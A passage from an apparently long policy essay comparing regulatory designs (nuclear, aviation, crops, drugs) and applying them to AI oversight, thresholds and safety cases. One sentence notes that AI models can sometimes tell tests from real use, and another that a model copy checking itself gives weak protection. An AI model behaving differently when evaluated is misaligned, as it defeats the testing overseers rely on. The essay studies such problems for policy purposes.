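American reactors became more reliable, with unplanned shutdowns falling steeply during the 1980s and 1990s. But this followed the reforms after Three Mile Island, including a new inspection body run by the industry, so it is hard to credit the 1974 split with much of the improvement. The split did end the arrangement in which the official responsible for building the next reactor could decide which safety questions about the current one received money.

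### The FAA after ValuJet

In 1958, Congress told the new FAA both to promote civil aviation and to make it safe. Flying became much safer over the following decades, so a dual mandate does not rule out progress on safety.

On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. A maintenance contractor had shipped old oxygen generators without the required safety caps, and they started a fire in a cargo hold that had neither a smoke detector nor an extinguishing system. The NTSB had recommended such equipment after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA had declined to require it because of the cost. Three months before the crash, FAA staff had suggested in an internal memo that the agency consider recertifying ValuJet from scratch, but senior officials did not act on it. After the crash, the transportation secretary and the head of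 the FAA publicly vouched for the airline, but it had to stop flying five weeks later.

That October, Congress removed the duty to promote air commerce from the FAA's charter and made safety the agency's highest priority. The change was smaller than it looked, because the FAA kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators who negotiated the final text wanted to address a public perception that promoting air commerce conflicted with ensuring safety. They wrote that they did not intend to change the agency's organisation or functions.

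The risk of dying on an American airline fell by roughly four-fifths over the next decade. A joint safety programme between the FAA and the airlines, better cockpit warning systems and newer aircraft are more plausible causes than a small change to the wording of a statute. In 1998 the FAA did require smoke detection and fire suppression in cargo holds like ValuJet's, but after 110 deaths it might have done so under the old wording too.

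There is also direct evidence that the old attitude survived. In 2008, twelve years after Congress had acted to end the conflict, a congressional committee heard that an FAA supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying 46 aircraft that had missed mandatory inspections for cracks. Inspectors who objected said their managers had ignored them. By then the FAA had a policy of treating airlines as its "customers".

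### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry as a normal part of their careers. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to provide a second check, but it was mainly advisory.

The tsunami of March 2011 flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off nearly all its power, and three reactor cores melted. An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made. It found that the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulators did not make TEPCO fix this. In the early 1990s, when the Nuclear Safety Commission was studying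 long power failures, it asked the operators to supply reasons why plants need not prepare for them. Before a public meeting in 2007, the safety agency asked a power company to arrange for people to ask favourable questions.

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry. The law restricted the return of the authority's staff to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority could also apply new standards to old plants, and from 2013 no reactor could restart until it met them.

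This case provides the strongest evidence of the three, because the new regulator made costly decisions that its predecessor had avoided. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant after security failures there, and in 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This strictness slowed the return to nuclear power, as did courts, local politics and the cost of upgrades. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and fewer than twenty had restarted by the end of 2026, so the country burned a great deal of imported gas and coal in the meantime. The authority's independence also has limits. In 2023 its commissioners voted four to one for a change that moved the rule on reactors' maximum operating life into a law that the industry ministry administers.

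### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler would have expected new charters to disappoint. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This is the classic statement of regulatory capture, a regulator's drift toward serving the industry it oversees. Stigler wrote that an industry may seek subsidies, control over who enters the market, restrictions on substitutes and fixed prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares and had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

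His explanation relies on how unevenly the costs and benefits are spread. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $20 million each and spare 100 million people a harm worth $2 each. The rule is worth having, since it prevents $200 million of harm at a cost of $100 million. But each company would pay lobbyists up to $20 million to stop it, while hardly anybody would give up an afternoon to save $2. Politicians need money and organised votes, and the companies can offer both.

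Stigler tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits in the 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farms used more trucks, and where railways faced less competition from trucks because they carried freight over longer distances.

Later economists and political scientists accepted that the stakes were uneven but doubted that industry generally wins. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, argued in 1976 that politicians seldom give one group everything it wants because the losers also vote. James Q. Wilson pointed out in 1980 that Congress had passed strict laws on pollution and car safety despite concentrated opposition, usually after a scandal or a skilful campaigner drew public attention. The airline industry also lost in 1978, when Congress ended controls on routes and fares that most of the large carriers wanted to keep.

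In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that scholars diagnose capture too easily. They wanted evidence of what the public interest required, that policy had shifted away from it, and that the industry had intended the shift and acted to cause it. They added that capture may weaken rules as well as create them. Stigler mostly had in mind firms that want rules to keep competitors out, but a company facing safety rules more often wants fewer of them.

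By that standard, several familiar signs of capture are weak evidence. Regulators hire from industry because that is where the expertise is, and they may agree with a company because it is right. There is stronger evidence of capture when managers overrule their own specialists in a company's favour without recording a technical reason, or when a regulator asks a company to write the justification for its own exemption, as happened in Japan. Long delays in adopting an accident investigator's recommendations are another sign, particularly if the only new information during the delay comes from the industry. If nobody can name a costly decision the regulator has made against its largest company, either the company is excellent or the regulator is weak, and an outside review should be able to tell which.

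### Control by the president

A regulator can be independent of industry and still depend on politicians. The NRC has been the main American test of this since May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In it he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". He told it to cut staff overall, reorganise in consultation with its team from the Department of Government Efficiency, set fixed licensing deadlines and shrink its outside panel of reactor safety experts to the legal minimum.

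The order also changed how the NRC should understand its job. A 2024 law already required it to regulate without "unnecessarily" limiting nuclear energy, a duty any good regulator should accept. Trump went further and wrote that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". This nearly restores the dual mandate that Congress abolished in 1974.

The complaint behind the order is partly fair, because the NRC has been slow and charges applicants by the hour. But according to the order's own figures, the NRC authorised a number of reactors after 1978, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. Companies had permission for the others and did not finish them, so the figures do not show that the regulator stopped the industry. Utilities had also cancelled many earlier reactor orders as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction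 costs rose.

In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whose term ran through 2029 (Pallone, 2025, *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner*). No president had fired an NRC commissioner before (Washington Examiner, *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The email to Hanson gave no reason, but a White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Even the American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors, objected that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay new reactors.

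A year later, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court settled most of the legal question in the president's favour. It ruled six to three that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind most independent commissions. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to voters. The majority also doubted that protected regulators are truly independent, because freedom from the president often leaves them more obedient to Congress.

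The ruling did not directly concern the NRC. Justice Sotomayor named it in her dissent among the agencies likely to lose their independence, according to Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), expects that members of dozens of commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. (The Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day, citing its distinct history.)

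The accountability argument has some force for safety regulators. The Three Mile Island investigators wanted an administrator the president could remove because nobody seemed to be in charge. But a president gets credit for faster approvals at once, while an accident that results from them may not happen until a successor is in office. Voters can punish only what they can see before the next election, and fixed terms were a way to protect decisions whose results take longer to appear.

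The NRC's present course shows how much can change at a regulator without open conflict. Its chair, Ho Nieh, says that the agency is aligned with the administration on faster licensing and that safety is not suffering. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said (Acharya, 2026). In a September 2026 letter, two senior Democrats counted 27 rulemakings under the order, covering 47 regulations (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). One rulemaking would remove the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and rely on fixed thresholds instead.

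A less conspicuous rule may matter as much for independence. *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* lets applicants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission use an earlier authorisation from the Energy or Defense Department as evidence that a design can perform its safety functions. Applicants must still show how that evidence meets the NRC's requirements and account for any changes. Reusing good test results is sensible, but the Energy Department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear power, so its judgement about a reactor it wants to succeed now counts towards the safety case.

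Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show within a few years whether these reforms are dangerous. The letter asks for better early evidence, including every formal objection from NRC staff and the results that would lead the commission to restore a rule it dropped.

### Where to put an AI regulator

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American business. Baird (2026) points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that NIST, the part of the department that runs CAISI, builds consensus standards and does not regulate. This location has advantages, because NIST knows how to measure things and companies may share unreleased models more readily with a body that cannot punish them. But it also creates a familiar conflict of interest, since a bad test result for an American model may hurt an industry that the department is supposed to help.

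Since CAISI cannot block a release, publishing its findings is one of its few ways to influence a company that ignores it. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing the Wall Street Journal). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack could help attackers. But that does not justify withholding everything, because an agency can classify the dangerous details and still publish its overall findings.

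Control has also moved towards the White House. The administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials there, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The center has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and the director before that lasted only days. Supporters of the move think it could bring the center more prominence and money, which is plausible for a small body with no legal powers. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry or the president. Outsiders cannot check who is right while the center's reports stay secret.

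In September 2026, Sunstein proposed a new AI Regulatory Commission with five members, including a chair. It could investigate companies, demand regular disclosures, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, possibly in public and classified versions. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

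He thinks the commission should in principle be independent, but that Congress probably can no longer make it so. He suggests that a president might instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. That seems weak, since Hanson lost his job despite having statutory protection.

Procedural rules are more promising. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a bare majority. If an AI commission needed four of its five votes to act, and no more than three members could share a party, the president's party could not weaken a rule alone. If the president fired the two opposition members, the remaining three could not act at all.

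Who gains when vacancies paralyze the commission depends on its powers. If companies need its approval before releasing a model, they will press the president to fill the seats. If they may release models unless the commission objects, the vacancies suit any company that wants no oversight. A designer who expects political interference therefore has a reason to prefer licensing, or at least to write basic duties into the statute so that they apply even when the commission can't make rules.

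The main objection to licensing is that an NRC for AI would stifle the field. AI developers replace their models so often that a review as long as the NRC's might not finish before the model is replaced. A safety-only agency would also have the lopsided incentive described earlier, and its caution would delay medical and defensive uses along with dangerous ones. These are good reasons to be careful about prior approval, but weaker reasons to leave oversight inside a department that promotes the industry, because a separate commission could rely on disclosure, inspections and penalties. Sunstein would also generally have the commission weigh costs against benefits, which gives it some reason to care about the benefits it prevents.

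Baird treats AI leaders' calls for regulation as a remarkable warning, because industries "do not typically lobby for their own regulation". Stigler thought they often did, to keep out competitors. The AI companies may well be sincere, and some of their evidence of danger is public. To guard against attempts to keep out competitors, Congress can check who would bear the cost of each proposed duty. A requirement that applies to every developer but that only the largest could afford to meet deserves particular suspicion.

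## Deciding what needs review and how safe is safe enough

Even a regulator with the power to refuse approval cannot examine everything, so the law has to settle what triggers a review and what an applicant must prove to pass one. If the trigger is too narrow, some dangerous products reach the market unchecked, and if it is too broad, the regulator spends its time on harmless ones. The United States and the European Union chose different triggers for genetically modified crops, though both faced the technology in the same years. The American trigger depends mainly on the product, meaning what a plant is and what people will use it for, while the EU trigger depends on the process used to make it.

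### The American trigger

In 1984 the White House formed a working group to decide whether laws written for older products were adequate for genetic engineering. The group concluded that they mostly were, and that relying on them would protect the public sooner than passing new ones. The resulting policy, the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (Office of Science and Technology Policy, 1986), assigned each product to an agency according to its use. The FDA would review engineered drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency engineered pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) engineered crops, in essentially the same way as they reviewed other products.

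In practice the method still mattered. USDA's authority over crops comes from laws against plant pests. Its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) explains that the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) therefore regulates an engineered plant if the donor of the new gene, the recipient or the vector that carries the gene is a plant pest. Many early crops met this test because engineers had carried genes into them with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. Developers could avoid review by using a different tool. In 2011 APHIS told Scotts, a lawn-care company, that its herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass fell outside the rules, because the company had shot the genes into plant cells with a "gene gun" and used no DNA from a plant pest. Scotts would have needed a permit if it had made the same grass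 with *Agrobacterium*.

A developer whose plant does fall under the rules can petition APHIS to release it from them, but must show that the plant poses no plant pest risk. In November 2026, APHIS asked for comments on a petition from the seed company Pioneer for an insect-resistant corn. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that APHIS compared the corn with the unmodified variety it came from and provisionally found no increase in risk. If that finding stands, APHIS must release the corn and has no further power over it under plant pest law. This standard is clear but narrow, because a crop could meet it and still encourage farmers to spray so much of one herbicide that weeds become resistant.

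USDA tried to move closer to the product principle in 2020. Its SECURE rule exempted certain plants that conventional breeding could have produced and replaced petitions with a quicker screening for the rest. Reviews took about 41 days on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that "a majority of GE and gene-edited plants now will escape any oversight".

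A federal court struck the rule down in December 2024, restoring the old one. By then at least 99 plants had received exemptions. The court found significant errors in how USDA had handled those exemptions and its separate authority over noxious weeds, according to *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024) from ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology. In May 2026 USDA asked the public whether it should continue to distinguish engineered organisms from conventional ones at all, since decades of reviews had not revealed a distinct set of risks. In June it sent the White House an interim rule with new exemptions, including one for plants that the Environmental Protection Agency already regulates, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026).

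### Gene editing in the European Union

The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms requires authorisation before anyone releases one, whatever its traits. It exempts an older technique called mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants. Gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place, mostly came after the directive, and it was unclear whether the exemption covered it.

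In July 2018, in a case brought by a French farmers' union, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene editing did not qualify for the exemption that let breeders sell plants altered by older mutation methods without authorisation. A breeder who deliberately changed a single letter of DNA therefore needed authorisation, even though one who caused thousands of random mutations with radiation did not. Many plant scientists thought this absurd, but the court's reasoning was more sensible than the result. It read the exemption as covering methods with a long safety record, which gene editing did not have. A new method may also let people make changes much faster, so experience with the old one is not a complete guide.

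The ruling was also hard to enforce. If an edited plant has the same DNA as a natural mutant, no laboratory test can tell them apart, so an inspector has to rely on the breeder's records. In a 2021 study, the European Commission concluded that the old rules were not fit for plants like these.

The EU's Parliament and Council adopted a new regulation on edited plants on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it came into force on 16 July but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and the older rules cover edited plants until then. The new regulation covers plants with targeted mutations or with genes from species that breeders could already cross with them. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the 2001 system.

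The law divides the plants it covers into two categories. It treats category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones and exempts them from most of the older rules, while category 2 plants still need a risk assessment and authorisation. An annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026) sets the limits for category 1. For targeted mutations, each change may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, or delete any number of them. A category 1 plant may have at most three such changes in any one protein-coding sequence and 20 in total for each copy of its basic genome. A plant with two copies may therefore have up to 40 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, up to 120.

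These limits are based on the number of changes, regardless of their effects. One deletion might disable a gene that keeps a natural toxin low, while twenty small substitutions might have no noticeable effect. The best defence of the limits is that a conventional breeder could produce the same deletion and sell the plant without this kind of review.

The law still regulates plants partly by how breeders made them, although EUbusiness, a news site, described it as a shift towards regulating them by their genetics instead. A breeder's method determines whether the law applies, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Under the law's one purely product-based test, a plant edited to tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the change. The preamble explains that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless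 of the breeding technique". By that logic, the test should also cover herbicide-tolerant sunflowers bred without gene editing, which European farmers already grow, but it doesn't.

### What farmers planted, and why

American farmers adopted engineered crops quickly after 1996. Herbicide-tolerant varieties grew on 17 percent of the country's soybean area in 1997, 68 percent in 2001 and 96 percent in 2025, according to UkrAgroConsult's *GE seed use in US sees uptick*, which summarises USDA data. Engineered varieties account for more than 90 percent of American corn and upland cotton, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of genetically engineered crops in the United States, 1996–2025*.

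EU farmers grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810 that the EU approved in 1998, and nearly all of it grows in Spain. The EU also approved a modified starch potato in 2010, but its maker, BASF, withdrew it from the European market two years later. Yet the EU has approved dozens of modified crops for import, and European livestock eat large quantities of modified soybeans from the Americas.

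Seed companies and many plant scientists blame the process trigger for this difference. It requires an expensive review of every modified plant, including those with familiar traits, and it makes the whole group look suspect. Others point to politics. European supermarkets began removing modified ingredients in the late 1990s, soon after the mad cow crisis had damaged trust in official assurances about food. National governments then repeatedly failed to agree on whether to approve crops for planting, even after the EU's own food safety scientists had found no problem. Since 2015, governments have been able to ban approved crops from their territory, and more than half of them have done so.

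The history of MON 810 supports the political explanation. France and Spain had the same law, trigger and approved seed, but France banned the maize in 2008 while Spanish farmers kept planting it, partly because the insect it resists is a serious pest there. The import approvals also show that modified crops could pass the EU's safety review. The American trigger was also partly based on process, yet it did not prevent rapid adoption. The process trigger probably raised costs and gave opponents more chances to intervene, but it can't by itself explain most of the difference in planting.

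The regulatory trigger probably matters more for gene-edited plants, because a small company may be unable to afford an EU authorisation for a minor change to a minor crop. The new law will provide a better test after July 2028. If farmers then adopt these plants widely, the old trigger was a large part of the obstacle, but not if supermarkets and farmers still refuse them. Governments will keep the right to ban category 2 crops, but not category 1, and seed bags for category 1 plants must carry a label, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

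### Prescriptive rules and numerical targets

Once a product is under review, the regulator needs a standard of proof. The simplest is a prescriptive rule, which tells the applicant exactly what to build or what limit to meet. The American dispute over emergency cooling in the early 1970s ended with one. Reactor owners must show by calculation that, if the normal coolant escapes, the metal tubes around the fuel will stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, or about 1,200 degrees Celsius. Such rules are easy to check, but they cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of, so a company can meet all of them and still have an unsafe plant. They also tend to assume a particular design. A limit on the temperature of metal tubes is of little use for a molten-salt reactor, whose fuel may be a liquid.

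A numerical safety target instead limits how often a disaster may happen and lets the applicant decide how to meet that limit. The best-known one in aviation covers catastrophic failures, usually meaning those that would cause the loss of the aircraft and the deaths of most people aboard. The expected rate of each such failure must be no more than one per billion flight hours.

Regulators worked this number out from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. A new design should therefore have no more than one such accident in ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

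100 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The recent record is much better than the target requires. No US passenger airline had a crash with more than one death between February 2009 and January 2025. These airlines fly at least 15 million hours in a normal year, so the target would have allowed about 1.5 catastrophes a year from system failures alone, or roughly 24 over those sixteen years.

This does not prove that every failure met the one-in-a-billion standard. At 15 million hours a year, the airlines would need almost 67 years to fly a billion hours, so nobody can test the number directly. Engineers calculate it from parts that fail often enough to measure. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which meets the target. But if one in every hundred failures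 of the first channel also disables the second, perhaps because they share a power supply, both fail about once in ten million hours, a hundred times more often than the target allows. Testing each channel separately would not reveal this shared weakness.

The target also applies only to failures that someone has classified as catastrophic. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct unintended activation of this software within seconds, so it rated the failure as less severe than catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion standard did not apply.

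### The reactor target and the record

Nuclear regulators commonly use a target of no more than one accident with serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. For a single plant this sounds remote. But the world has about 440 power reactors, and together they would have

440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 accidents a year,

or one about every 23 years. A world with three times as many reactors would expect one about every eight years unless each reactor became safer. This is one reason for the stricter target of one in 100,000 that the IAEA's safety advisers recommended for new plants, which would mean one accident in about 227 years for today's number of reactors.

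The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the target would have allowed about two accidents. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. (A few smaller or experimental reactors also suffered partial melting.) The difference could easily be chance, because even if the true rate were one in 10,000 reactor-years, three or more accidents would happen over that period about a third of the time.

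The comparison looks worse if one counts reactors instead of accidents. Three cores melted at Fukushima, which makes five in all. If reactors failed independently at the target rate, the chance of five or more meltdowns would be only about one in twenty. The Fukushima meltdowns were not independent, since one tsunami disabled all three reactors. This is a serious problem for the target, because engineers who assess one reactor at a time can miss an event that damages several. We cannot tell from this record whether today's plants meet the target, since two of the three accidents happened before regulators adopted it and operators have made many changes since.

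The number also doesn't directly measure harm. At Three Mile Island, for example, the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. Regulators therefore often set a separate, stricter target for large releases.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, for example that a fire on an oil platform will not kill the crew. The developer breaks this into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. These might be that detectors will pick up the fire, that walls will contain it and that people can reach the lifeboats. A regulator can accept the evidence for the walls and still reject the argument because smoke would block the route to the boats.

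Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, wanted operators to think through the hazards of their own platforms instead of just complying with a list of rules. This helps when designs vary or change quickly, because a company can explain a new design without waiting for a new rule.

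A company can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14. The aircraft's recent safety case should have identified the danger of fuel near a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people involved had assumed from the beginning that the aircraft was safe. A regulator that accepts safety cases needs specialists who can challenge them and look for what they leave out.

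### Why AI has no accepted number

AI developers and regulators have no accepted equivalent of aviation's target of one in a billion per flight hour. One difficulty is choosing the unit. A target of one failure per billion requests could be far too weak, since a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail about once a day. A target per model would ignore how many people use it and what it can control. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so using a second copy to check the first gives much less protection than a second, independent system gives an aircraft.

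Evidence of safety is also hard to get. Developers train a model instead of assembling it from parts with known failure rates, so they cannot calculate its overall failure rate as aircraft engineers do. If a model passes 3,000 random tests without a dangerous failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion clean tests. Those tests would also have to resemble real use, and models can sometimes distinguish the two. Attackers make the problem harder because they search for the rare request that causes a dangerous failure.

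Existing laws define the harm to be prevented but not how unlikely it must be. California's SB 53, the frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no maximum probability for such an incident. Instead, the largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess these risks and which thresholds they use, which in effect lets each company set its own safety target.

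The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a fair argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against safety cases, which developers can revise with each model. In a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments a developer could make in a safety case. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe even if someone wants it to. As models improve, that argument becomes harder to support, and the developer has to show that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe or that the model can be trusted. California does not require a developer to persuade any official of this before release.

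### Which developers the AI laws cover

Without a direct measure of danger, legislators have used the amount of computation in training and the developer's revenue to decide who has the heaviest duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's thresholds. (Illinois has a similar law that adds independent audits.)

| Law | Training computation | Developer's annual revenue |
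|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ operations | more than $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ operations | more than $500 million |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" duties | more than 10²⁵ operations | no threshold |

A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, times the number of tokens, the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens would need

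6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the EU's threshold and well below the American ones.

Computation is a useful trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts, and more of it has generally produced more capable models. But it is a process-based trigger and has much the same weakness as the EU's old rules on gene editing, because two models with the same abilities can fall on different sides of the line. Training methods also improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and about 4 × 10²⁴ in three, below every threshold in the table. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or get better results from an existing model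 by letting it work longer on each problem.

The thresholds can also miss specialised models. In 2025 the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences using roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants because they worried about misuse. A less careful developer could include them and still stay far below the thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a much lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

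The same trigger can catch a harmless model. A company might use 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model that performs poorly, or one that mainly makes videos and gives no useful help with weapons or cyberattacks. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model with similar abilities. California requires its technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

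Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its model. Taking ability to pay into account is legitimate, and it reduces the risk that safety rules will keep small competitors out. But a company can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it sells anything, or give the model away. In California, such a company would not need a safety framework, though it would still have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model. Meanwhile, a large retailer that trained a big model to manage its warehouses could exceed the revenue threshold because of its grocery sales.

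Requiring both high computation and high revenue spares many harmless developers, but a dangerous model escapes the heaviest duties if either its computation or its developer's revenue is too low. If meeting either threshold were enough, the rule would cover well-funded start-ups with low revenue, but also every large company that trains even a modest model. A test of what the model can do would be a better second step than revenue, much as a plant's treatment under the EU's new plant law depends first on how a breeder made it and then on the result. But someone would have to run those tests before the developer knew which duties applied, and the developer would have a reason to prefer a low score.

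## Giving or refusing approval, and the effect of deadlines

A law that requires products to be reviewed must also specify what happens during the review and what happens if the authority never decides. Under prior approval, nobody may sell or use a product until the authority approves it. Under notice and a waiting period, a developer tells the authority its plans and may go ahead after a fixed time unless the authority objects. Under recall after harm, the developer can start at once, and the authority steps in only when it has evidence of damage.

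| Procedure | Who has to prove the case | If the authority does not decide | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The developer | The product stays off the market | Delaying something useful |
| Notice and waiting period | The authority, using the developer's information | The product goes on sale when the period ends | Allowing harm, if the authority is short of staff |
| Recall after harm | The authority | The product stays on sale | Allowing harm |

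A waiting period can work much like prior approval or much like no review, depending on how busy the authority is. Suppose developers submit 20 products a year and an agency can review 12. Under a waiting period, eight products a year reach users without a finished review. Under prior approval, those eight join a queue, which after three years holds 24 products, or two years' work. In 1976 Congress set a waiting period for new industrial chemicals, under which manufacturers had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before production and could generally begin if it took no action. In 2016 Congress changed the law to require the agency to reach a finding on each new chemical before production could begin.

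How much delay is worth accepting depends mostly on how much damage the worst products would do. Suppose that 95 of 100 new products would each bring $10 million of benefit a year, and the other five would each do damage D before anyone could recall them. A one-year review that catches four of the five harmful products costs 95 × $10 million = $950 million in delayed benefits and prevents damage of 4D, so it is worth having if D is more than about $238 million. If a deadline cuts the review to six months and reviewers catch only three harmful products, the deadline saves $475 million but lets through one more harmful product. It is therefore a good idea only if D is below $475 million. People who disagree about deadlines often disagree about D, or about how many more harmful products the extra six months would have caught.

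### How American drug law moved from recall to approval

American drug law has used all three procedures in turn. Before 1938 a company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937 a Tennessee firm dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the result as "Elixir Sulfanilamide". It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA tracked down most of the supply, but its only legal basis for seizing it was that the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

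Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe. A company could start selling the drug 60 days later unless the FDA objected or extended the wait, to 180 days at most.

Thalidomide tested this arrangement. A German company had sold it since 1957 as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, thought the safety evidence was poor and told the company that it was incomplete. Each new submission started a new 60-day period, and she kept finding the submissions inadequate. Meanwhile, doctors in Europe reported nerve damage in patients, and in November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after a paediatrician linked it to birth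 defects. Thalidomide caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children around the world. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Richardson-Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it described as research.

The 60-day waiting period kept thalidomide off the American market only because one reviewer kept restarting it while the company complained to her superiors. A less stubborn official, or one with more applications to review, could have let the 60 days run out without deciding that the drug was safe.

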